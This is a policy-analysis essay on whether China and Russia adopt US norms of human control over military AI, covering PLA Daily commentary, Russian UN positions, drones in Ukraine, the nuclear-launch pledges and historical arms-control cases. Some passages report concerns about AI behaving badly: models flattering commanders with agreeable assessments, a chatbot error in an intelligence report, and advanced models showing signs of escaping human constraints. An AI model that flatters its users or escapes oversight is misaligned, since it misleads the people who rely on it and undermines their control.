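The PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), regularly tells officers that AI must not replace commanders. It belongs to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the PLA. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for phrases that explicitly give a human commander the final decision or the responsibility for it. Lim found 45 articles with such phrases in 2018 and 153 in 2025.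 Articles about AI rose from 967 to 2,513 between those years, so the reminders grew slightly faster than the coverage, from about one for every 21 articles on AI to one for every 16.

Lim acknowledges that a keyword search shows how often the paper uses a phrase, not whether officers believe it. But these articles are written in Chinese for Chinese officers, so they are better evidence of what the military leadership wants than a speech at a foreign summit is.

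Many of the articles concern AI that doesn't work well enough. On New Year's Eve 2024 the PLA Daily argued that AI lacks self-awareness and must remain "a tool guided by human judgment", according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) describes a later article about the tendency of AI models to agree with their users. Developers train models partly on human feedback, which can produce this tendency. A commander who already favours a plan may get an assessment that supports it and leaves out the alternatives. The PLA Daily warned that this would make miscalculation, losses and collateral damage more likely.

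China Military Online's *保持积极态度和理性认识，在拥抱智能中有效驾驭智能*, a third article from the newspaper, advises officers on how to use AI without surrendering command to it. It tells them to treat human judgment as the last "gate" before a decision and to take back control as soon as a system's orders conflict with the plan. Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan, who wrote the article, also warn that autonomous units given too much freedom might pursue destruction so single-mindedly that they break the rules of engagement or even cross "political bottom lines".

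The last phrase supports Mark Metcalf's view that Chinese officers think about autonomous weapons in terms of the Party's interests. So does an experiment in which a computer commander had supreme authority over all branches of the PLA in simulated wars, but was confined to a laboratory. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* cites the principle that "the Party commands the gun", under which only the Central Military Commission may command the armed forces. Designers might also confine a new and unreliable system for ordinary technical reasons, so the experiment doesn't prove that ideology was the cause.

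However, Lim found that most of the newspaper's articles argue that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war, a less political reason that an American officer could also give.

The Party's wish for control could also lead it to rely more on machines. In January 2026 the Chinese defence ministry announced investigations of General Zhang Youxia and General Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the military with substantial operational experience. Of the six people Xi Jinping had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, only one was left, a discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field. Lim argues that Xi's purges and his enthusiasm for AI both stem from a lack of full trust in his commanders' competence. Fear that machines will escape the Party's control gives a leader a reason to keep officers in charge of them, but he also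 has a reason to prefer the machines if he distrusts the officers. Soviet leaders did not face this choice with nuclear locks, which took power away from officers without giving it to software.

Some senior officers want machines to do more than the newspaper recommends. A major general who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University wrote in China Military Science, a leading military journal, that algorithms should draw up the best plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time. Syzov (2026) summarized the article for Ukrainian readers in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting. Another article in the same issue recommended combining human and machine decisions and using algorithms to help commanders.

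### What China has built

For years Xi has pushed the armed forces towards what Chinese doctrine calls "intelligentized" war. CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* describes the doctrine as three overlapping stages, in which an army acquires modern machines, then connects them through information technology, then adds AI. At a Politburo study session in July 2026, Xi called for wider military use of autonomous technology and AI.

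China's armed forces have said that they use AI on several kinds of weapon, including unmanned ones. The PLA Daily article on sycophancy says they are also rapidly bringing generative AI into command, intelligence and war games. An official newspaper has little reason to warn about systems that nobody uses, so the article is fairly good evidence that these systems are spreading. It does not show how many units have them or what decisions they influence.

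Evidence about particular weapons is weaker and older. Bode and colleagues list three Chinese loitering munitions, the CM-501, CH-901 and WS-43, which circle over an area until they find a target and then crash into it. All three can reportedly fly by themselves and identify and locate targets. The reports don't establish whether they can also attack without an operator's approval, which would make them autonomous weapons. Chinese manufacturers have also displayed robots armed with machine guns at trade fairs, which shows that they want to sell the robots but not that any military uses them.

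China lacks some of the hardware it wants. At least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces have tried to get advanced chips from the American company Nvidia, according to Syzov. A shortage of chips could slow deployment but also leave less computing power for testing.

As of 2023, Bode and colleagues had found no public Chinese law or order against developing autonomous weapons, and little information on whether the military was working on its own limits. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether "human control" appears in the PLA's orders or only in its newspaper. They also don't know how many trials a Chinese drone must pass, or whether an officer has ever rejected a drone that failed them.

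### Which ideas China borrowed

China has taken much of its vocabulary for military AI from abroad. The 2022 working paper divides an attack into "observation, orientation, decision, action", the cycle that the American fighter pilot John Boyd made famous. The PLA Daily distinguishes between humans in, on and out of "the loop", as Western writers do. China also wanted its ban to follow the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons. China's call for human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life resembles one of eleven principles that China, Russia, the United States and other governments agreed on in Geneva in 2019.

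These examples show that Chinese officials read foreign work and take part in international debates, but not that the Pentagon's conduct persuaded China. Since Chinese and American texts both draw on the 2019 principles, they could resemble each other even if neither country copied the other.

Other ideas have older roots in China. Mao Zedong taught that people, not weapons, decide wars, and in 2018 the PLA Daily called humans the "leading factor". The Party's command of the army is also a domestic principle. Both ideas predate the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, and they would give China a reason to keep people in command even if the United States had never written a directive.

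Chinese civilian policy has also become more cautious. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, the news site ifeng reported. That month an essay from Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that a sudden, self-reinforcing growth in AI's abilities could threaten human survival. Neither text is an order to the armed forces, and rules for civilian companies may never reach them. But both are evidence of a motive for military caution, because a government that fears losing control of a chatbot has similar reasons to fear losing control of a weapon. China was not following the current American example, since Donald Trump told the Pentagon that same year to remove "unnecessary barriers"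 to AI.

China may have borrowed the fear of losing control of AI from abroad, though not from the Pentagon. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that Chinese writing had no established definition of "loss of control" for AI. It therefore starts from the ordinary Chinese meaning of control and a text on command technology. The centre has held talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. Scientists and think tanks may therefore have done more than governments to spread worries about AI between China and the United States.

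Beijing has also begun to use American conduct as a warning. In March 2026 a reporter asked the Chinese defence ministry about the Pentagon's demand that companies allow unrestricted military use of their AI. The spokesman, Jiang Bin, criticized letting algorithms hold "the power of life and death" over people. The ministry titled its statement *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, which means roughly that humans must lead military AI and prevent it from getting out of control. The statement is weak evidence of Chinese practice, because a Chinese spokesman has reason to criticize the United States whatever China itself does.

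China may have learned more from an American mistake that nearly harmed it than it would have from a successful American test, because the mistake was visible. In spring 2026 American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to help write the report, and the error came from the chatbot. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found it. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) relays this account from CNN and quotes Shen Yi, a professor in Shanghai, who warned against putting speed before verification.

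The Chinese scholars Ding and Jiang (2025) argue in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* that China should greatly strengthen its AI-enabled forces while promoting global rules and looking for areas in which to cooperate with the United States. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA colonel, said in mid-2026 that the two countries should lead in writing the rules and not wait for Europe (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). Neither proposal includes China accepting a restriction before the United States does.

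### Russia's case against new rules

Russia's position has changed little since 2018, when it told the Geneva talks that existing weapons with a high degree of autonomy should not count as autonomous weapons. In *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), it called existing law "sufficient" and opposed both a treaty and a pause in development. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, it still saw no "convincing reasons" for new restrictions. Russia argues, much as American officials have, that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and protect civilians from the errors of tired or frightened operators.

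In May 2023 a Russian diplomat said that Russia had priorities other than human control. In its 2025 written submission, however, Russia called human control "an important constraint" and said that responsibility for using a weapon rests with the official who assigns its mission. Russia also insisted that each state should decide what human control means in practice.

The submission then lists eight ways to exercise control, including limits on a weapon's targets, area and running time; tests in real operating conditions; trained operators; and the ability to switch a weapon off in time. Most have a close counterpart in the American directive. But Russia also lists reliability and control over the manufacture of parts, so by this standard making a weapon well counts as some human control over it. It also says that either a human operator or an "upper-level control system" should be able to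 intervene, which could mean one machine supervising another if that system is a computer.

Russia accepts several of these practices but rejects Western terms for them. In its 2025 submission, Russia called it "inappropriate" to bring in concepts such as predictability, reliability and traceability, which it said politicize the discussion. "Reliable" and "traceable" are two of the Pentagon's five principles. Yet Russia argued in 2021 that limits on targets and running time could make autonomous weapons more predictable, and its 2025 list of controls begins with reliability.

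Russia seems to object partly because the norms have Western sponsors. In a statement at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, it opposed making "responsible use" the only basis for future regulation but said that treaties or softer agreements might rest on other concepts. This resembles its objection to the American pledge on satellite tests. Bode and colleagues emphasize Russia's desire for as much freedom as possible to modernize its armed forces. The two motives are compatible, since a government that wants freedom of action will readily find fault with a rule's sponsor.

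In 2022 Russia adopted an internal concept for how its armed forces develop and use weapons with AI. According to Gerald Mako's *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026), the concept sets out guidelines for human accountability. Russia cites it to the United Nations but quotes none of its provisions. It may contain rules as strict as the American ones or very few rules, but either way foreigners can't compare it with what Russian units do.

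### How much autonomy Russia uses in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced far more evidence about Russian weapons than there is about Chinese ones, but most of it reveals little about autonomy. It is hard to establish after an attack whether a person or the weapon chose the target. In 2021 a UN panel suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted soldiers in Libya without human control, and many newspapers called this the first use of autonomous weapons in battle. The manufacturer's chief executive said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. A recovered drone may show what its software could do, but not which mode it was in during the attack.

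The evidence about Russian systems varies in the same way.

| System | What the evidence shows | Strength as evidence of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range drones guided by optical fibre | A cable gives the operator live control and a way to abort | None, and good evidence that a person controls the attack |
| Lancet loitering munition | The Lieber Institute article counts it among AI-assisted drones | Weak, because the article identifies no strike in which software chose the target |
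| Shahed long-range drone | The same article groups it with the Lancet | Weak, for the same reason |
| Systems that designate targets for missiles | Russian officials say that they include AI | Weak, because the claim comes from officials praising their own weapons |

Russian officials have also exaggerated their military's use of AI. In 2022, the head of the defence ministry's AI department claimed that almost all of Russia's high-precision weapons used it. Bode and colleagues report that observers described Russia's use of AI and autonomy early in the war in Ukraine as minimal. That judgment is now old, and Russia has had several years of war in which to improve.

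Electronic jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator. An army can respond by connecting the two by cable or by letting the drone finish the attack alone. Russia has used cables on a large scale since mid-2025. This keeps a person in control, but Russia probably chose cables because they work, not because of any norm. If Ukraine finds a good way to stop drones on cables, Russia will have a stronger reason to choose autonomy.

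Human control has not protected Ukrainian civilians from these drones. Russian operators have used them to chase individual civilians, a practice known as a "human safari", according to the Lieber Institute article. The operators could see their victims and could have called off the attacks. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in the war in 2025, 120 per cent more casualties than in 2024. Keeping a person in control helps when a weapon malfunctions or misidentifies a target, but not when that person intends to kill a civilian. The American directive's safeguards against unintended attacks would therefore do little to protect civilians from deliberate attacks, even if Russia copied the directive completely.

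### Where Moscow and Beijing differ

Russian and Chinese officials have held consultations on the military use of AI. A Russian spokesperson said afterwards that the meeting "confirmed the closeness of the Russian and Chinese approaches" and that the two sides needed to cooperate further, mainly through the Geneva talks. This account comes from CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site summarizing a newspaper report, and the claim of closeness is Russia's own. In their papers, the two governments agree on some points and openly disagree on others.

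| Question | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Should a treaty ban any autonomous weapons? | Yes, those with all five characteristics | No |
| Does existing law suffice? | Argued in 2016 that legal reviews of new weapons were not enough | Yes |
| Should states sort autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones? | Yes | No, because the choice would be political |
| Who decides what human control requires? | Each state, for "acceptable" weapons | Each state |
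| Are the summits on responsible military AI useful? | Takes part in them and endorsed one text | Calls them "destructive" |

China's main proposal would sort weapons into good and bad, which Russia specifically rejects. But the two countries agree that each state should decide for itself, and this matters more in practice because China's ban would cover very few weapons. Nearly everything either country is likely to build would fall under national rules, as Russia prefers.

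The difference was more visible in September 2026. The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats tried to delete passages in Geneva that month, including requirements that AI weapons work predictably and reliably and that people review targets chosen by AI before a strike. The Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, relayed the story, and the PLA's website published it as Tan (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a headline that accused both countries of weakening safety provisions. Beijing evidently did not mind embarrassing its Russian partner along with the United States. It is unclear from the story whether China defended the requirements during the negotiations.

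Some Chinese experts also see Russian military AI as a danger. Wu (2025), in *俄罗斯人工智能军事化的新进展、动因及安全影响*, warns that it raises the risk of accidental war between Russia and NATO and makes it harder to say who is responsible for starting or joining a war. Wu also says that Western export restrictions, backward chip technology and the loss of skilled people are holding back Russia's military AI. These problems could make it harder for Russia to test its weapons properly, even if it wanted to.

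China is more likely than Russia to follow American norms. It already uses much of the same language about military AI and has its own reasons for caution, though those reasons may lead it to adopt similar norms without an American example. Russia is fighting a war in which jamming gives autonomous weapons an advantage, and it objects to Western rules partly because they are Western.

China can also learn from Russia. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) states that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge gained in war. Russian officers can tell their Chinese counterparts which drones got through Ukrainian defences, but they have much less reason to track how often a drone hit the wrong target.

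## Human control over nuclear launch and major military operations

China has accepted one American principle about military AI. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, two years after the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment. In November 2026 Xi and Donald Trump also agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Of all the episodes in military AI, this one looks most like a rival following a democracy's example. But the wording changed each time, and Russia appears to have adopted none of these commitments.

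### The Western commitments of 2022

In the summer of 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" makes the promise broad, because before a leader decides anything, satellites and radars collect data, officers interpret it, and planners offer a choice of responses. If one of these steps is critical, a person has to take part in it, even if it is mostly automated.

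An unintended nuclear launch would probably bring retaliation, so it would be a catastrophe for the country that launched as well as for its target. Each government therefore benefits when the other keeps humans in control of launches, and gives up very little by doing the same. As with nuclear locks, a government can want a mutual promise of human control without sharing the other side's values.

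One attraction of automation is that a system could retaliate even if an attack had killed everyone entitled to order it. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that faster missiles were leaving a president too little time to respond and that the United States should consider an automated system. The US government did not adopt the idea. The reasoning should appeal more to a country with fewer missiles and a less developed warning system, such as China. The American pledge does little to weaken it, because a Chinese planner who wants automatic retaliation fears a deliberate American attack, which a president could still order under the pledge.

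### How China came to make the same statement

The United States spent about a year trying to get China to agree to human control over nuclear launch. In November 2023, days before Biden and Xi met in California, the South China Morning Post reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear warheads. The two leaders announced only that their governments would talk about AI. American and Chinese officials also discussed nuclear arms control that month, but China did not continue those talks, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

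In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the Western commitment, and neither did. Later that month American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva, and issued no joint statement. In September the Seoul blueprint on military AI included the nuclear commitment in nearly the same words as in 2022. China sent a delegation to Seoul but did not endorse the blueprint.

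Two months later, in Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House summary that Lonergan quotes. The Chinese government's summary included the same point. This was much narrower than the Western promise because it covered the decision but not the actions that inform it.

Beijing has not explained why it agreed in November to something it had not endorsed in September. The November statement may have been easier to accept because it was a single sentence agreed between two presidents, which treated China as an equal and committed it to nothing else. The Seoul blueprint was a long text with many other clauses, and most of its endorsers were friendly to Washington. Timing may also have mattered, since Trump had just won the American election and Xi had reason to want relations in good order before Biden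 left. Two years later, anonymous sources told the South China Morning Post that Beijing saw progress on nuclear questions as a way to steady the whole relationship, according to a summary by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026).

No public evidence suggests that China had planned to let software launch its missiles and then dropped the plan. The Communist Party insists on controlling the military, so it would hardly have wanted to give software that power. Xi probably made the statement because the United States kept pressing for it, and it was easy for him to make because it suited the Party's own interests.

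A month after Lima, the United States went further when Congress made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. China appears to have published no comparable law or order.

### Two accounts of the Washington summit

On 20 September 2026, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries tell each other about AI incidents that affect national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept export controls on chips out of the proposal, and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

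Their accounts use different terms. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the channel one for "SI incidents". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, though most specialists use it only for machines far more capable than people. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese State Council used "AI" throughout its version. CCTV's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing respected the American term.

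The second difference is more important. The Chinese account of the leaders' conversation, which Lonergan also quotes, includes the principle that "AI must be kept under human control", while the American passage on the dialogue and the channel includes no principle. In 2024 American officials were asking China to put human control in writing. By September 2026 China was volunteering it, though in wording so general that it could refer to chatbots as well as missiles.

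Neither government's announcement defined "incident." The term might cover a drone that strays over a border, or a program that breaks into a foreign network without orders. A channel could help most in the second case, because the victim would otherwise have to guess whether the attack was ordered or accidental. A channel also has an advantage over a principle because each side can see whether the other uses it. If China learned of an American accident from the newspapers rather than through the channel, it would know not to rely on the channel.

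The dialogue seems to have started on time. Both governments had scheduled the next exchange for November, and on the 11th Sputnik ran a headline that Bessent had announced a new round of talks.

### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that one of the main achievements of the trip was an agreement on military AI. He described it in three ways, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes:

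- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are three different rules. Suppose a general approves an offensive and then releases two thousand drones that choose their own targets for two days. The offensive satisfies the last version because a human launched it. It satisfies the middle version only if the drones' attacks don't count as major actions. Read literally, the first version forbids it, because the drones make military decisions with no human involved. The first version would also forbid any autonomous weapon that the Pentagon's directive permits.

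Bessent did not define "major", and no official on either side appears to have done so since. He also did not define "involved", which could mean anything from choosing the targets to watching a screen. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent's phrase "when it says that both sides agree" suggests that he had a text in mind, but none has become public.

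China's account of the same meeting is less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi advising Trump that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, but does not mention the armed forces. The fuller Chinese version, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), adds that Trump proposed closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", but also leaves out military operations. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

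No Chinese official appears to have confirmed or denied Bessent's version. Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a specific agreement, or Xi may have agreed to something specific that Beijing preferred not to publish. The first seems more likely, because when the two governments agreed on a sentence in Lima, both published it. Still, a Chinese spokesman could easily have corrected Bessent if Beijing had found the claim unwelcome, and the PLA's own newspaper already publishes much the same message for officers.

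### Russia and the Perimeter system

Russia has not publicly matched the Western commitment or the one China made. It could do so with little change to its stated policy, since its published nuclear doctrine already reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president.

One complication is Perimeter, a launch system that the Soviet Union brought into service in the mid-1980s and that Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Soviet leaders had it built because they feared that American missiles fired from nearby could kill them before they gave an order. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on Soviet nuclear communications, and from Bruce Blair, who publicly described the system in 1993.

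According to Yarynich, the leadership switches Perimeter on in a crisis by sending a preliminary authorization. A small crew in a deep bunker then waits. If the crew loses contact with the leadership and sensors register the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions on home soil, it launches rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these rockets fly across the country, they broadcast launch orders to any surviving missiles.

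Perimeter was semi-automatic, and people made the final decision. Soviet designers had considered a version without a crew, but the leadership rejected it. Yarynich thought the system made war less likely, because a leader who trusted it to retaliate could wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching at once.

Much less is certain about the system today. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that it existed and was on duty. Outsiders do not know whether Russia has automated more of it since, or whether the crew has any real discretion. The officers have orders to launch when three lights come on, so they may take part in a launch without having much control over it.

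Even so, Russia could probably sign the sentence from Lima and keep Perimeter unchanged, as long as a leader sends the first authorization and a crew takes the last step. The broader wording of 2022 would be harder to accept, because it also covers the information behind a launch decision, and Perimeter's sensors supply much of that. Moscow may also find uncertainty about who controls Perimeter useful, since a public promise would make the system less frightening. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to Perimeter by its nickname, the Dead Hand, while quarreling online with Trump, who then announced that he had moved two nuclear submarines.

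Russia has also lacked a forum for making such a promise. American and Russian officials met three times under Biden to discuss strategic stability, but the United States broke off the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

### The three-way talks

That seemed about to change in November 2026. Sputnik relayed a South China Morning Post report in which sources said Chinese, Russian and American officials had been preparing for weeks for a meeting of the three presidents in Shenzhen. One source said the officials were focusing on areas where they could agree, "particularly" the role of AI in nuclear command and control. Working groups had discussed AI in critical weapons systems and a possible joint statement against nuclear war.

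Only the statement against nuclear war made it into the final declaration. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points and does not mention AI. Three points concern United Nations reform, refined petroleum supplies and the limits of the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the presidents reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation.

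Nobody has said who dropped the pledge. Any of the three governments could have objected, the sources could have exaggerated how far the talks had got, or the officials could have left AI for the new dialogue. But if the sources were right, the three governments picked this as one of the easiest things to agree on and still could not publish a sentence about it. That would weaken the view that the pledge requires so little of governments that every nuclear power will eventually make it.

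The new dialogue at least gives Russia a place to make the pledge. The Arms Control Association also noted that Xi, in his published remarks, did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts in their arsenals before China will negotiate. He may have left it out only for that occasion.

### How much did China copy?

| Date | Who made the statement | What humans should control |
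|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| September 2026 | China, on the Washington summit | AI in general |
| 19 November 2026 | China, on the Shenzhen meeting | AI in general |
| 20 November 2026 | Bessent, speaking for both sides | "Major" military actions |

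The 2024 statement is the only one involving China that appears in both governments' accounts. It is good evidence that China copied the norm in words. China had passed up earlier chances to make such a statement, the United States kept asking, and the sentence Xi accepted is recognizably a shortened version of the Western one. American diplomacy very likely changed what China said. The United States had kept humans in charge of its nuclear weapons for decades, but that example alone had not produced a Chinese statement.

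It is much harder to argue that China changed what it does. Few leaders want to give up their most important decision, and Xi has spent years making sure that the armed forces answer to him. Such a leader is in a harmony game, in which he keeps humans in charge whatever the Americans do. A leader who came to fear a surprise attack might decide differently, but his choice would depend on how many missiles he expected to survive one, and very little on American promises about AI.

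Other countries also have no way to check a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. The software that controls nuclear forces is among a country's most closely guarded secrets, and after about forty years, foreigners still don't know how automated Russia's Perimeter launch system is.

Specialists worry most about the gap between the wording of 2022 and that of 2024. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false and told his superiors. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches. Suppose that software does Petrov's job and reports to a president, with 98 per cent confidence, that an attack will arrive in ten minutes, and that another program has already ranked the possible replies. This arrangement keeps the promise made in Lima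 because the president still makes the decision, but the president has very little time or independent information on which to base it. Lonergan argues that AI creates new and potentially destabilizing risks as it enters the decision-making of two nuclear powers, which can happen without either of them handing over the launch itself.

### Can the words lead to anything?

People who value the statement reply that agreements have to start somewhere. They can point to the sentence about nuclear war in the Shenzhen declaration. When Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on that sentence in 1985, it also required no concessions and was not binding. Two years later they signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles and let inspectors check compliance.

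The later history of Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" is less encouraging. The five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. In February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American long-range nuclear weapons. Reagan and Gorbachev followed their statement with a treaty because both already wanted one, not because the statement made them want it. It did give them something to refer to, and it can do the same for Xi and a later American president.

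The United States and China have already built somewhat on the Lima statement. If Bessent's account is accurate, a principle about nuclear weapons has spread to conventional operations in two years, under an American president who has otherwise told the Pentagon to remove barriers to AI. The September agreement also created a place to discuss what the principle means. The easiest next step would be to define "major". It would be more useful for each side to list the tasks in nuclear warning that it will always leave to people, which would restore most of what the word "informing" covered in 2022. That would be harder, because each side would reveal something about how its warning system works.

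Either government could also simply publish the Shenzhen understanding. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

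## What separated the norms that were copied from those that were not

The table compares cases beginning with nuclear locks in the early 1960s. China's promise about nuclear launch is one of the latest. "Cost" means what the rival's decision-makers stood to lose through restraint, as far as the evidence shows. The United States is the rival in only one case, landmines, because other countries gave them up first.

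| Norm and rival | Who restrained itself first | How far the rival copied | Cost to the rival | Could others see a breach? | Simple norm? | Pressure | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear locks, Soviet Union | United States | Practice | Low | No | Yes | None | Decades |
| Nuclear locks, China | United States | Unknown; Washington refused to help | Low | No | The idea, not the device | None | Unknown |
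| Civilian nuclear security, China | United States | Practice | Low | Yes, on visits | No | None, but much training | Since the 1990s |
| Germ weapons, Soviet Union | United States and Britain | Words, in a treaty | High | No | Yes | None until 1990 | Words since 1972, practice never |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, Soviet Union and Russia | United States, after Soviet proposals | Most of the practice | Low | Partly | Partly | None | At least into the 2000s |
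| Conduct at sea, Soviet Union | Neither | Rules and practice | Low | Yes | Yes | Harassment in kind | Well over a decade, with lapses |
| Conduct at sea and in the air, China | Neither | Words and rules, uneven practice | Probably high near its coast | Yes | Yes | Protests and publicity | Rules since 2014, practice on and off |
| Commercial hacking, China | United States, by its own account | Words and some practice | High | Partly | No | Criminal charges, threat of sanctions | About two years |
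| Satellite tests, Russia and China | United States | No words or rules, but matching conduct | Low | Yes | Yes | UN votes | No test since 2021 |
| Landmines, Russia | Treaty members | Not at all | High | Yes, when it used them | Yes | Stigma | – |
| Landmines, United States | Mostly treaty members | Some rules and practice | Low | Yes, when it used them | Yes | Stigma | On and off until 2025 |
| Pentagon rules and declaration, Russia and China | United States | Some similar words, no endorsement | Low to endorse, unknown to carry out | No | No | Invitations | Too early to say |
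| Human control of nuclear launch, China | United States, Britain, France | Words | Low | No | Yes | Repeated requests | Two years so far |
| Human control of nuclear launch, Russia | United States, Britain, France | No public promise | Low for the narrow version | No | Yes | Invitations | – |

Bessent's account of a wider promise about major military operations would make a fifteenth row, but China has not confirmed it.

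### Reading the columns

How much a rival had to give up best separates the norms that were copied from those that were not. In ten rows, outsiders know roughly what the rival did as well as what it said. In six of those, restraint meant giving up little, and the rival's conduct largely matched the norm for years. In the other four, restraint meant giving up a lot, and the rival ignored the norm, followed it unevenly or dropped it after about two years. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reach a similar result in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, using a history that goes back to ancient bans on poison. They think a weapon's military value is the biggest factor in whether states want to limit it.

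A match in all ten cases is too neat, though, because anyone who knows how a case ended can easily decide how much the state must have stood to lose by restraining itself. An analyst in 1971 who considered only military value might have rated germ weapons as easy to give up, since many Soviet officers thought them unnecessary, and would have wrongly expected Moscow to keep the treaty. The scientists and officers who lived off the programme were the ones who stood to lose.

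The political scientist Jeffrey Legro found something similar in the Second World War. His article *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) compares submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of poison gas. The culture of the armed forces predicted restraint better than the strength of the rule did. Militaries tended to hold back from ways of fighting that didn't suit their culture and to escalate with those that did.

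The burden of complying with a norm is a poor predictor of whether a state will endorse it. Moscow signed a germ weapons treaty that it had no intention of keeping, while Russia and China refused a pledge on satellite tests that would have been easy for them to keep. Who sponsors a norm and the occasion for endorsing it seem to matter more, as with the satellite pledge and Xi's statement in Lima.

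The visibility of breaches predicts whether a rival kept a norm less well than cost does. Others could see a breach in six of the ten cases, and the rival largely kept the norm in four of those. It kept the norm in two of the four cases where breaches were hidden or only partly visible, but with so few cases that difference is not meaningful.

Visibility should matter mainly when a rival is tempted to cheat. Scharre and Lamberth note that satellites and spies are sometimes enough to check compliance without inspectors. According to Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the difficulty of checking depends on how easily an inspector can tell military from civilian use and how deeply the technology is built into armed forces and the civilian economy. War on the Rocks explains that biotechnology is difficult on both counts, because the plant around a suspicious fermenter may be full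 of trade secrets that have nothing to do with weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that the number of companies involved and the worldwide spread of research skills also undermined inspection of biology. All of these obstacles apply to military AI.

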